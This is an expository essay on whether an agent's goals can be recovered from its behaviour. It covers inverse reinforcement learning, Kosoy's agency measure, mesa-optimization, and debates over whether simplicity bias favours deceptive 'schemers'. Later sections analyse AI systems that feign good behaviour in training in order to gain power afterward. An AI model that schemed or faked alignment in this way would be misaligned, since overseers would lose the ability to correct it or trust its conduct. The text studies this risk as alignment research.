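Armstrong and Mindermann write about humans, but their theorems hold for any policy. The theorems assume an observer who knows the whole policy, which is slightly more realistic for a neural network than for a person. An experimenter can run a network on any input, as often as necessary, without changing its weights, but no one could find out what a person would do in every possible situation.

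The conjecture transfers less well to neural networks, because anchoring, cultural differences and the Allais paradox are not evidence about an agent that has learned to solve mazes. For each network, it is an open question whether the shortest program for its policy contains something we would recognise as its goal.

A more important difference is that training doesn't choose a planner and a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an observer who has a policy and must choose such a pair to explain it. Training adjusts a network's weights in response to the policy's outputs, and never compares (p_π, 0) with (p_g, R_π). Such pairs are different descriptions of one function, so a prior over functions can't favour any of them over the others. We therefore can't conclude from them that a simplicity bias produces agents that want nothing, or agents that hate whatever they do.

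The theorems limit what we can say about a network's goals once we know its policy. In the corridor, the decision-tree prior gave "always move right" a probability of 8/13 after training. Suppose we assign each policy the goal in its simplest pair, and that this pair is always one of the three degenerate ones. If it is (p_π, 0), every policy gets the zero reward, and we would be certain that the agent wants nothing. If it is (p_g, R_π), the goal "press right" has a probability of 8/13. If it is (−p_g, −R_π), the goal "avoid pressing right" has that probability instead. Which of these results we get could depend on a difference of a few bits between programming languages, even though the network's weights would be the same in all three cases.

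## Assumptions that rule out degenerate pairs

Excluding the three degenerate pairs by name takes only about two bits, but near-copies then replace them. A lasting fix has to assume something about agents in general, for example that they pursue their goals fairly well, or that their goals concern outcomes rather than moves. Behaviour alone can't confirm such an assumption, so we need some other reason to believe it about the particular agent.

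### A planner that makes random errors

The most common repair is to fix the planner. In *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, the observer assumes a noisy planner like the one that Skalse and colleagues consider, with

P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a)),

where β is again the agent's reliability. Entropy is a measure of randomness. Of all the policies with a given expected return, this kind is the most random, so the observer assumes as little as possible about the agent beyond how well it does. At β = 0 the agent moves at random, and as β grows it approaches an optimal agent.

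This assumption removes two of the degenerate pairs. If every reward is zero, every move has the same Q, so the zero reward explains only an agent that moves at random. The pair with both signs flipped would need a negative β, which we can rule out by requiring β to be positive.

The maximum-entropy planner still allows a policy-matching reward, in a slightly different form. In this planner, the value of a state is V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s, a)), summed over the moves. For any policy π that gives every move a positive probability, the matching reward is R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s). If the value of every later state is zero, then Q equals R, the sum is Σ π(a | s) = 1, and the value of the present state is also zero. So V is zero everywhere, and the agent chooses each move with probability π(a | s). This goal copies the policy, so its description is about as long as the policy's.

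But once we fix the planner, a preference for simple goals can help choose between goals. For the agent that takes the shortest path through one ten-by-ten maze, a copy of the policy takes about 142 bits, while naming the exit takes seven. The fixed planner contains the maze and its description adds no bits, so naming the exit is shorter by about 135 bits.

Many errors aren't random, which is a problem for this repair. For example, the greedy agent in the corridor wants the coin and follows L R R when the coin is in cell 1. Suppose an observer takes Q to be the best return available after each move, with γ = 0.9 and β = 10, and sees the agent move once from each cell. The probability of these three moves is about 0.00004 if the agent wants only the coin, and about 0.44 if it values the right end at 1 and the coin at 0.9. The observed moves are therefore about 11,000 times as likely under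 the wrong goal. Every further round of three moves multiplies the odds by the same factor, so more data makes the observer more confident in the wrong goal.

The model of random errors also has to exclude agents that do worse than chance. Orseau and colleagues use a planner that picks one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and they average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If there are only two moves and one of them is always better, their formula gives a particular sequence of T moves with k mistakes the probability

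1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k)),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to place k mistakes among T moves. Ten correct moves have a probability of 1/11, and so do ten mistakes, because the average includes agents with ε close to 1. With two moves, this planner can't tell a goal from its opposite. Keeping ε below 1/2 would fix that, at the price of assuming that agents do better than chance.

### One goal for many environments

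Another fix is to require that a single goal explain the agent's behaviour in many environments. Amin and Singh's procedure shows that this is a powerful test if we know that the agent plans optimally.

If we don't know the planner, the test removes none of the degenerate pairs. We can treat all the environments as one large world whose state includes which environment the agent is in. The agent's behaviour in that world is a single policy, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, that every goal fits every policy, still applies. Kosoy (2023) notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that if a goal rewards following a given policy, that policy is optimal whatever the agent believes about its environment.

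Observing an agent in many environments makes it harder to explain its behaviour as a long list of moves. A table of arrows for a hundred ten-by-ten mazes takes about 14,200 bits. A search routine of, say, 2,000 bits, together with the goal of reaching the exit, covers those mazes and any others whose maps the agent sees. However, the indifferent planner can also contain the search routine, with only a few more lines. Observing many environments can therefore show that an agent's behaviour comes from something like a search, but not which part of the search program is the goal.

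The demand also assumes there is one goal to find. A network could learn a separate habit for each kind of environment in its training, and then the best single goal would be an artificial summary of those habits.

### Goals that reveal competence

People often credit someone with a goal after seeing a result that would be unlikely by chance. If an archer hits the bullseye ten times, we conclude that she was aiming at it. Kosoy has proposed a rule of this kind for agents. It gives a utility function U the probability

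Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr_{π′∼ξ}[U(π′) ≥ U(π)].

Here U(π) is the expected utility of the agent's policy π, and ξ is a prior over policies. The denominator is the chance that a policy drawn from ξ does at least as well as the agent. It is small when the agent is unusually good at achieving U, which makes U more probable. The numerator halves the probability for each extra bit in the description of U.

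In her own text, Kosoy gives a utility function U the score log₂(1/Pr[U(π′) ≥ U(π)]) − K(U), and she measures how *agentic* the policy π is by the highest score over all utility functions. She computes expected utility over all computable environments, weighting simpler ones more heavily. The full version also searches over the agent's beliefs about its environment and penalizes their complexity. She slightly prefers a variant that replaces the first term with the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well. It is an open problem whether the two variants always agree up to a constant.

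The corridor is small enough to work out the competence term by hand. Let ξ be uniform over all 64 policies, and let U be the return summed over the three starting cells and the two sides the coin can be on, with γ = 0.9. For "press right", U is the number of inputs on which the policy moves right. The table shows how well "always move right" does on five goals.

| Goal | Policies that do at least as well as "always move right" | Factor from competence |
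|---|---|---|
| Reach cell 5 | 1 of 64 | 64 |
| Press right | 1 of 64 | 64 |
| Get the coin | 20 of 64 | 3.2 |
| Zero | 64 of 64 | 1 |
| Avoid cell 5 | 64 of 64 | 1 |

The rule gives no credit to the zero goal, because every policy achieves it equally well, or to "avoid cell 5", because the agent is as bad at it as any agent could be. The rule therefore distinguishes a goal from its negation, which a simplicity prior over pairs could not do.

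The rule doesn't require the agent to be nearly optimal. The policy of the greedy agent that wants the coin is among the best eight of the 64 policies at getting it, so that goal gets a factor of 8. The goal with a reward of 1 for the right end and 0.9 for the coin gets a factor of 64, because the agent's policy is the only optimal one for it. This gives the second goal a three-bit advantage, but adding a second reward of the right size may well take more than three bits. In that case the rule selects the coin, whereas the model with random errors assigned ever more probability to the wrong goal.

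But an agent can have a goal and be bad at achieving it. If an agent wants to reach cell 1 but confuses its two moves, the rule would assign it the goal of reaching cell 5, unless its confused beliefs were simple enough to describe. The rule therefore assumes that agents succeed at what they want more often than at what they don't want.

"Press right" is the policy-matching goal, and so far nothing in the rule counts against it except its length.

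### Why the prior over policies matters

Suppose a policy is a list of T moves with N options each, and ξ is uniform over all such lists. Let the utility function U_π be 1 for acting exactly as π does and 0 for anything else. Only one list in N^T achieves it, so the denominator is N^(−T). U_π is about as complex as π, so the numerator is about 2^(−K(π)). The score of U_π is therefore about

2^(T log₂ N − K(π)).

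This copy of the policy can outscore a genuine goal. Suppose N = 4, the policy takes 500 bits, and the agent really has a goal that takes 50 bits. The goal determines nine moves in ten, and the others make no difference to it. The copy scores 2^(2T − 500). The genuine goal gets credit only for the moves that matter to it, so it scores 2^(1.8T − 50). After 2,250 moves the copy scores higher, and the gap keeps growing. This happens because, under a uniform ξ, every predictable move counts as an achievement, including moves that serve no purpose.

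Kosoy avoids this by making ξ a simplicity prior, so ξ(π) is about 2^(−K(π)). The chance of matching π exactly is then about 2^(−K(π)), which cancels the numerator. The copy therefore scores only a constant, however many moves we observe. Kosoy uses the same reasoning to argue, against Armstrong and Mindermann, that behaviour alone can reveal an agent's goal.

How far ahead of the copy can a genuine goal get? The following derivation is original. Take a known environment and a planner p* that returns an optimal policy for any utility function U. The policy p*(U) does at least as well as π on U, and its description takes at most K(p*) + K(U) + c bits. So the chance of drawing a policy that does at least as well as π is at least about 2^(−K(p*) − K(U) − c). Putting this into the score gives

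log₂(1/Pr[U(π′) ≥ U(π)]) − K(U) ≤ K(p*) + c.

The complexity of the goal cancels, so a genuine goal scores at most about K(p*) bits higher than the copy, where K(p*) is the length of the planner. The score is also at most about K(π) − K(U), because π does at least as well as itself.

These limits are high in some cases. If the planner and its model of the world take 10,000 bits, a simple goal could be up to 2^10,000 times as probable as the copy. In the corridor the limits are very low, because the policy "always move right" takes only a few bits. Kosoy suggests reading the agency measure as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency, and this policy's description has hardly any bits.

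A commenter on Kosoy's post raises a related objection. A very effective agent might get a low score just because it finds the best plan by explicit search, which takes only a short program. Kosoy agrees, and regards the version that ignores computing time as a toy model.

Counting computing time makes the rule far better at recognising goals that are easy to state and hard to achieve. Under Levin's Kt, the complexity of p*(U) includes the logarithm of its running time. If p*(U) searches every sequence of 40 moves with four options each, it tries 2⁸⁰ sequences, which raises the limit on a genuine goal's lead by about 80 bits. If ξ instead excludes every policy that takes more than a fixed time, as a network's fixed amount of calculation might suggest, p*(U) may be excluded too. The limit is then the length of the shortest fast program for the policy minus the length of the goal. For AlphaGo's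 policy network, that could be millions of bits, while the copy gains nothing.

### What the rule leaves open

The rule can rank goals without singling one out. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is perfectly rational for two utility functions, the two are nearly equivalent, meaning that near any possible history one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. "Perfectly rational" here means following AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected utility over all computable environments. Replies to the post showed that the conjecture is false as stated, because the policy may remain optimal when one changes the utility of everything that follows an action the agent never takes.

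Another counterexample uses a very simple policy that always takes the same action. This policy is optimal for two utility functions that both depend on how long a particular pattern lasts at the start of the agent's history, but neither function can be turned into the other by multiplying and shifting it. The counterexample's inventor notes that the policy isn't agentic by Kosoy's measure, and that a similar example with an agentic policy is hard to find. A weaker version of the conjecture might therefore be true for strongly agentic policies. Kosoy expects no such stability for other policies and says there is no canonical way to give a rock a utility function.

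*Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* proposes a way to measure an agent's intelligence without first specifying its goal. The measure is the agent's tendency to achieve *convergent instrumental goals*, such as acquiring energy, which help with almost any final goal. The paper then looks for changes to the agent that leave this measure the same. For example, a machine with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of making staples would both collect energy, and would differ only in what they finally made. The setting that accounts for this difference behaves like a goal.

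The approach would rule out the zero goal for any agent that gathers resources effectively. However, it needs a fixed architecture, and according to the essay, not every setting in an architecture is free to vary. In one of its examples, an agent stores a value for each state it can reach. Two end states can have any values, but the starting state's value must equal the larger of the two, so changing that value alone breaks the agent instead of giving it a new goal. Some goals also affect intelligence. An agent that wants everything immediately will neglect to gather resources, so this measure would rate it as unintelligent, however well it pursued what it wanted.

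### Agents compared with devices

The methods so far assume that the system has a goal. Orseau and colleagues drop that assumption when they compare agents with devices. One of the degenerate pairs, an indifferent planner with a zero reward, is a device, so the possibility that the system wants nothing becomes a rival hypothesis that can be tested against the evidence. The policy-matching reward never comes up in their experiments because the only goals they allow are the four balloons in their grid world.

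Their device model predicts each move from the square in front of the system and the system's last move. Six kinds of square and four directions give 24 contexts, and the model learns separate probabilities for the four moves in each. The agent model combines the four balloons with the planner that errs at rate ε. Another version lets the agent occasionally switch balloons, and Orseau and colleagues report that a system that changes its goal can still count as an agent if the changes are rare.

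Suppose the system faces a balloon in the distance and moves straight towards it for ten steps, and that no other move would be as good. Under their formulas, the device model treats this as the same move made ten times in one context and gives it a probability of 6/(11 × 12 × 13), or 1/286. The agent model gives it 1/4 for the choice of balloon times 1/11 for the ten correct moves, or 1/44, if we ignore the small contributions of the other balloons. With equal prior odds, the probability that the system is an agent is 87% after ten steps and 95% after 20.

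A ball that happened to roll towards the balloon would get the same 87%. The agent model does better here because it has one unknown error rate, while the device model has three unknown probabilities in each context. A device prior that favoured simple rules, such as "keep going", could reverse the result, as the decision trees did for "always move right" in the corridor.

The result also depends on how heavily we penalise planning. Orseau and colleagues consider a device prior that penalises long computations, but point out that it may make everything look like an agent, because devices are penalised for computing the same moves that agents get from planning without a penalty. They suggest correcting for this by doubling the penalty on the length of agents' goals. This might balance the two sides, but there is no obvious reason why the right factor should be two.

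### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use the noisy planner to measure how goal-directed an agent is. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), applies to a known utility function, a class of possible utility functions, or a set of variables the agent might care about. For a known utility function, we predict the agent's moves with the noisy planner, set to the reliability that fits best, and with a baseline that gives every move the same probability. MEG is the average log probability of the agent's moves under the planner minus the average under the baseline.

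For example, suppose the goal is to enter cell 5 at once and the agent is in cell 4. If it always goes right, the best noisy planner predicts this with certainty, and the gain is one bit. If it goes right 75% of the time, the gain is 0.19 bits. If it goes right 25% of the time, the gain is also 0.19 bits, because the available planners include ones that do worse than chance. MEG therefore gives a goal and its opposite the same score, so telling which one the agent has requires checking whether it does better or worse than a random agent.

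The measure also depends on which situations we count. In training, the coin is always on the right, so "always move right" scores a full bit per move for both the goal of reaching the right end and the goal of getting the coin. If we weight all six inputs equally, the policy still scores a full bit for the right end but zero for the coin, because a planner that predicts moves towards the coin loses at least as much when the coin is on the left as it gains when the coin is on the right.

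*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that rescaling the utility function leaves its score, MEG, unchanged, and that MEG is zero for variables the agent can't influence. It also computes MEG for policies in small Markov decision processes. In one experiment, the policy stayed optimal as the goal region grew longer, which made the task easier. Doing well at an easy task should count for less, since many policies succeed at it by accident.

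A footnote in the paper suggests ruling out the policy-matching reward by leaving the agent's actions out of the variables its goal can depend on. A goal can then depend on where the agent ends up but not on which move it made. This excludes the wall-follower in the maze, because no reward for being in certain cells makes its choices uniquely best.

The restriction doesn't help in the corridor. With the coin on the left, each of the eight training-consistent policies is the only optimal one for some reward that depends only on the cell the agent enters. For example, the policy that shuttles between cells 2 and 3 but walks to cell 5 if it starts in cell 4 is optimal if each entry into cell 2 or 3 is worth 1 and entering cell 5 is worth 10.5. From cell 3, shuttling has a return of 10, compared with 9.45 for walking to the right end. From cell 4, walking to the right end has a return of 10.5,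 compared with 10 for going back to shuttle. (Dividing all the rewards by 10.5 keeps them within the usual limits.) This goal is unnatural, but it concerns only outcomes. The restriction also excludes some goals that people do have, such as never telling a lie whatever the consequences.

### What a simplicity bias supplies

None of these assumptions follows from the fact that random or trained networks tend to compute simple functions. That bias gives each policy a probability, but it doesn't imply that the agent's errors are random, that it does better than chance at what it wants, or that its goal concerns outcomes. Training does select for competence at earning the training reward, but in the corridor an agent can earn that reward by pursuing either "get the coin" or "reach the right end". Developers choose how many environments to train on.

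The simplicity bias could supply only one component of Kosoy's rule, the prior over policies ξ. We could replace ξ with P, the probability that a network with random weights implements each policy. The denominator would then be the probability that a random network does at least as well as the agent, which we could in principle estimate by sampling.

This substitution can let the copy outscore the genuine goal. The copy previously scored only a constant because ξ and the penalty on goals used the same measure of complexity. But a policy can have a short program and still be very improbable for a network. Suppose the program for a maze-solving agent takes 2,000 bits, and random weights compute its policy with probability 2^(−100,000). The copy then scores 2^(98,000). Suppose also that the genuine goal, "reach the exit quickly", takes 50 bits, and that the policies that do at least as well,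 for instance by choosing differently between equally short paths, are together 2^(5,000) times as probable as the agent's own. The genuine goal then scores 2^(94,950), which is less than the copy's score. In general, the copy scores higher whenever these policies are together more than 2^(K(π) − K(U)) times as probable as π.

The bias can't serve as Orseau and colleagues' device model either. P(π) includes the probability of any networks that compute π by planning towards a goal, so it is the probability of the behaviour under the device and agent descriptions together.

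If anything, a bias toward simple policies makes goals harder to attribute. A policy's agency score can't be much higher than its complexity, so very simple policies always score low. Kosoy also conjectures that if a computable procedure turns coin tosses into policies, the average agency score of those policies is at most about the complexity of the procedure. Drawing random weights for a given architecture is such a procedure, and its description is short. If the conjecture is true, random networks are rarely very agentic, even when their weights are complex. Training is also such a procedure, but its description includes the training environment and the reward, which may be complex, so trained networks could score much higher even if the conjecture is true.

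The simplicity penalty on the goal, 2^(−K(U)), would still need a separate source. One could try to base it on how often random weights compute the utility function U. Under that measure, the copy would again be as simple as its policy. But the network that controls an agent only has to compute the agent's moves, not a utility function.

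## Goals represented inside the network

A network that only has to output moves may still compute internally how good each outcome would be. Many chess programs contain a rule that scores positions and a routine that searches for moves leading to high scores. A programmer can find the rule, read it and replace it. If a trained network has similar parts, its goal is part of its mechanism, and two networks with the same policy can have different goals. A preference for simple mechanisms could then favor shorter goals directly, because a shorter goal would shorten the network's whole description.

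*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an *optimizer* if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective that it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained network that searches in this way, and its *mesa-objective* is the objective it uses to score its options. The paper distinguishes this from the *behavioral objective*, which perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's behavior. Arguably everything has a behavioral objective, but a bottle cap's may be only the policy-matching reward for behaving like a bottle cap.

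### Why training might produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons to expect mesa-optimizers. One concerns where the work of finding good actions takes place. Training can do the work in advance, by tuning the network's habits, or the network can do it afresh in each situation. They measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose that the environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and that training supplies P bits in total. A network that does x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) bits to find, and training spreads whatever is left over the N situations. Each situation then gets

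(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits of work. Hubinger and colleagues don't specify f, so suppose for illustration that f(x) = x² and P = 10,000.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Bits per situation with no search | Bits per situation with the best amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

Search is hardly worth having when there are ten kinds of situation, but when there are a thousand, training does best to put all its optimization into finding a search routine. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, one of which is that a search routine is equally hard to find however varied the environment is. They contrast tic-tac-toe, where a few rules give perfect play, with chess and Go, where the best programs of 2019 relied on hand-written search.

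Their other reason is that a network can compress a complicated policy by storing a method for finding it. Suppose a network receives the map of a maze and has to output a path, but trains on only one long, complicated maze. A list of every turn would be long, while a program that solves mazes in general is fairly short. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a network that can solve any maze, even though the network has seen only one.

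The table of arrows is shorter than a 2,000-bit search routine only when the maze is small. It takes about 142 bits for a typical ten-by-ten maze and becomes longer than the routine at about 36 by 36 cells, where it takes around 2,090 bits.

A policy can also be compressed without a search. The left-hand rule has seven nodes as a decision tree, solves every maze that has no loops, and contains no goal. It is shorter than both the table and the search, so a bias toward short descriptions would favour it unless training also rewarded short paths. Compression therefore favours general rules over long lists, but whether the shortest general rule is a search depends on the task and on how strictly training scores performance.

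Search also takes time. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimizers and a penalty on computing time to disfavour them, because tuned habits run faster. They mention a speculative conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A network that makes a single pass through a fixed number of layers for each move resembles such a circuit. A network that can store intermediate results and return to them has more time to search.

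Gradient descent may also fail to reach a search routine that would perform very well, because it improves a network in small steps. Hubinger and colleagues think a large part of the routine might have to be in place before performance starts to improve.

### Adding up the length

Suppose that a network does contain a model of the world, a planner and a goal. The length of its description is then roughly

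length = world model + planner + goal given the world model.

The last term is the extra length needed to specify the goal once the network has the world model. If the world model already includes a concept of coins, specifying the goal only requires picking out that concept. Hubinger used a sum of this kind in a talk about deception, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (published under his forum name, evhub, 2022). In Carlsmith's description of this toy analysis, all the systems compared have the same world model and planner, so they differ in length only because of their goals.

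Suppose two networks each use 10,000 bits for their world model and planner together, but one has a goal of 50 bits and the other a goal of 60. Their total lengths are 10,050 and 10,060 bits. If each extra bit halves a network's probability, the one with the shorter goal is about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as probable. This ranking, which the bound for optimal agents couldn't provide, depends on the assumption that each network stores its planner and goal in full and uses them to produce its moves.

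So the argument from simple networks to simple goals goes through if three things are true:

- Separable goal: the network has a *goal slot*, a part that holds its goal and that someone could change while the planning machinery stayed the same.
- Shared machinery: the networks we compare have equally long world models and planners.
- Mechanism length: the bias in training favours networks whose internal mechanism has a short description.

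The table shows how the argument can fail. It gives invented lengths, in bits, for three agents that all collect coins in training.

| Agent | World model | Planner or habits | Goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants hydrogen, and collects coins as a means to it | 9,000 | 1,100 | 10 | 10,110 |
| Wants coins | 9,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 10,040 |
| Has habits that lead it to coins, with no stored goal | 4,000 | 3,000 | None | 7,000 |

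The agent that wants hydrogen has the shortest goal but the longest description, because it needs 100 more bits to work out that coins will help it get hydrogen. The two agents with goals therefore have different machinery. The agent with habits has no separable goal, and its description is the shortest. Different invented numbers would change the order, but the bias would still act on the total length rather than on the length of the goal alone.

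Robert Kirk, in a comment on evhub's talk, disputes the difference between deceptive and honest systems that the sum depends on. A deceptive system behaves well in training to serve some other goal, so its world model has to include a full specification of what training rewards and a pointer to it that the planner can use. If an honest system has the same world model, its goal can be that same pointer. That would probably make its goal about as short as the deceptive system's, which is also a pointer to something in the world model. If the honest system can manage with a simpler world model, the deceptive system has the longer description. Kirk adds that a long-term goal is useless without a planner that can plan for the long term, so giving a system such a goal may take more than a small change to its goal slot.

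The assumption about mechanism length has little direct support. Hubinger and colleagues cite the finding that networks tend to fit simple functions even when nothing in training explicitly penalises complexity. This can help explain why a network would learn to search instead of storing a table, since a search routine and a table for one maze give different outputs on other mazes. But those experiments don't distinguish between networks that compute the same function through different internal mechanisms.

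### How much a simple goal could save

Carlsmith applies this accounting to *schemers*, AI systems that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A great many long-term goals could motivate such a plan, so training could settle on a very simple one. A system that behaves well because it wants what its developers want needs one particular goal, which may be complicated. Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things equal, and tries to estimate how much length this would save.

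He first estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept such as honesty. Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal took only one parameter would save 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model.

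Even this overstates what a schemer saves, because a schemer also has to understand honesty if its developers are going to test for it. It saves only the parameters needed to turn the concept into a goal, which might be no more than a pointer meaning "go for that". Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take many more parameters to represent, but a system that already has both concepts doesn't obviously need more parameters to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

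Pointers could still differ in length if the network stored simpler concepts in places that were easier to look up. In Carlsmith's illustration, pleasure is the 15th entry in an internal database and wabi-sabi is the 125,355th. Those numbers take 4 and 17 bits to write, so the pointer to pleasure is 13 bits shorter. Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on this picture, which assumes a particular way of storing concepts. Even without that assumption, a schemer might still have the advantage of choosing whichever goal was easiest to point at.

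To estimate how large this advantage could be, he imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion. Each concept can have its own 50-bit label, so with reasonably efficient labels the average pointer takes no more than 50 bits. If each bit takes one parameter and the simplest honest goal has a pointer of average length, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He concludes that the differences are plausibly "very small indeed", though he expects the details of the calculation to be tricky.

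How much a 50-parameter difference matters depends on why training favours simplicity. The explanation Carlsmith finds most compelling is that a simpler algorithm leaves parameters free for other tasks, which increases reward. In a network with a trillion parameters, freeing another 50 would make almost no difference. But if each extra bit halves a network's probability, being 50 bits simpler multiplies the schemer's odds by 2⁵⁰. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training selects networks this way. In the experiments with seven-bit inputs, the probability of a function did fall at about that rate in strongly biased networks. But those experiments didn't measure how probability varies with the length of one part of a mechanism, so Carlsmith's estimate puts an upper limit on the difference in bits but doesn't show how much that difference matters.

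He also gives a reason why a bias toward simple functions might not carry over to goals at all. The bias may help networks learn because patterns in the real world tend to be simple. But unless there are objective moral facts, a network has no true goals to discover, so a preference for simple goals wouldn't help it in the same way. A very strong preference for simple goals would also weaken the motive for scheming, because a system gains nothing by scheming to preserve its current goal if training will keep replacing that goal with simpler ones however well it behaves.

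### From compressed concepts to simple goals

Some writers on AI safety argue that AI systems may develop simple goals because of the nature of intelligence, rather than because of which networks are most probable. More intelligent systems find more patterns in the world, which lets them represent it more compactly, and their representations of goals might become simpler too. The simplest goals may be those that let an agent score many small parts of the world separately and add up the scores, with no limits on where or when they apply. One example is making as many copies as possible of some tiny pattern. Rewards in training might not prevent a drift toward such goals, since a system that behaves well for strategic reasons behaves in much the same way whatever its final goal is. These writers usually present the argument as a reason to take the drift seriously, not as proof that it will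 happen.

The weak point is the step from a shorter description of a goal to a simpler goal. Suppose an agent in a longer corridor wants to end up in cell 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. At first it must store five numbers. Once it learns the concept of an odd number, it can store "odd" and the length of the corridor. Its representation of the goal is now shorter, but it still wants to reach the same cells, and the compression gives no reason to expect that to change.

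Sometimes, though, an old goal has no good translation into new concepts. An eighteenth-century chemist might have wanted to collect pure phlogiston, the substance that burning materials supposedly gave off. Modern chemistry has no such substance. The chemist would have to remember the whole discarded theory to keep exactly the same goal, so it would be simpler to switch to a related one, such as collecting hydrogen. Pressure toward simplicity can therefore change what an agent pursues, but only when the old concepts no longer fit what the agent has learned. Even then, the new goal need not resemble making endless copies of a tiny pattern.

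Highly compressed knowledge is also slow to use. An engineer who understands the physics of steel still keeps tables of how much weight beams can carry, because working out each figure from first principles would take too long. A more intelligent system might likewise keep its detailed knowledge after learning general principles, so its goals could stay detailed too.

The combined complexity of the world model, planner and goal also depends on which concepts the network has. "Get the coin" is short to specify in a network that already has a unit for the coin, and "reach the right end" is short in one that has a unit for the right-hand wall. Which of the two goals is simpler could therefore differ between networks with different world models. Changing the description language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but this doesn't settle which goal is simpler, because the constant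 can easily be more than the 13 or 50 bits at issue in Carlsmith's estimates. To say which goal is simpler for a particular network, one would have to know which concepts it has and how it stores them.

### The case against goal slots

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject *goal realism*, the idea that a network has an underlying goal that explains its behaviour. They defend *goal reductionism*, the view that a network learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and that people may describe the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. If they are right, a network has no underlying goal whose length we could add to that of the rest of the network, and a simplicity bias could affect its goals only by affecting its behaviour.

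They mainly dispute the counting argument that training will probably produce a schemer because far more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good behaviour. They compare it to an argument that networks can't generalise. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers after training on only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. With 19,999 possible sums, about 10 to the power of 430 million functions fit those 992 problems, and nearly all of them give wrong answers elsewhere. The number of functions that behave badly is therefore a poor guide to what training produces.

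Belrose and Pope dispute the argument that goals can sensibly be counted, even though functions can't, because goals are more fundamental. They reply that this argument requires the network to have a goal slot, a component that could hold any goal, and that goal slots are inefficient. They quote Beren Millidge, who argues that a system that can pursue any goal equally well has to keep information that is irrelevant to its present goal, and can't take shortcuts that suit that goal alone. Belrose and Pope also observe that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts.

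Belrose and Pope also argue that a system's explicit objective may be a poor guide to what it does. Their example is a system for planning hospital operations, in which a language model proposes several plans, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Its behavior depends on the language model's proposals as well as on the classifier. With a huge number of plans to choose from, it would pick ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Belrose and Pope don't expect it to blackmail anyone, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans and wouldn't give its lowest estimates to elaborate schemes.

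This example shows that one can't predict the system's behaviour from a short description such as "avoid lawsuits". It is weaker evidence that the inner objective is irrelevant, since someone who knew the classifier in detail could predict that the system would choose to clean. The classifier consists of millions of parameters, so the goal is complicated even though its label is short. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system coherent objectives, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

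Belrose and Pope compare goal realism to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view of frogs. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots, and where most such dots are flies, either aim would feed it equally well. Fodor held that there must be a fact about which one the frog is aiming at, and he attacked the theory of natural selection because it couldn't determine which. Belrose and Pope side with Alex Rosenberg, who denies that frogs have aims that precise. By the same reasoning, it may be a mistake to ask whether an agent that has only seen coins at the right-hand end of a corridor really wants the coin or the right end.

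That view is reasonable for the reflex agent, which steps toward the coin without representing it as a goal. It is harder to accept for an agent that has a map, marks one square as the target and checks each move against it. If overwriting the mark would send the agent elsewhere, the mark explains the behaviour, and a reductionist could say that the mark is the goal. Belrose and Pope acknowledge in a footnote that goals could be reduced directly to internal states. They prefer to reduce goals to behaviour because they think a goal can't change without changing what the agent would do in some possible scenario.

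### Replies to the critique

One reply is that general-purpose search might be one of the compressed solutions that allow networks to generalise. A network that has to solve many unfamiliar problems can't store a separate method for each. People often deal with a large problem by breaking it into smaller ones and solving each in turn, which requires temporary goals. A network that worked like this would need somewhere to hold its current goal, and that need would justify the added complexity. Training the whole network at once could still produce such a component, just as natural selection acts on whole animals but has produced separate organs. The argument is informal because general-purpose search has no agreed definition and nobody has proved that it would be the shortest solution for a network.

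Even if the reply is right, it supports a goal slot whose contents keep changing. A courier can use the same map to reach any address. Similarly, a network might use a learned rule to fill the slot with whichever goal suits the situation, such as the instruction it has just read. Compression would then favour a short rule for choosing goals rather than a single simple goal that the network pursues everywhere.

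A later review of Belrose and Pope's essay notes that Hubinger and John Wentworth both defended a corrected form of the counting argument in the comments. A commenter on the review argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same point. A program that specifies only "The goal is" is shorter than one that specifies "The goal is helpfulness", and whatever random bits follow become the goal. Because those bits are free, many more settings of the network match the shorter program. Simple functions correspond to more weight settings for the same reason, so this form of the argument doesn't imply that networks should fail to generalise.

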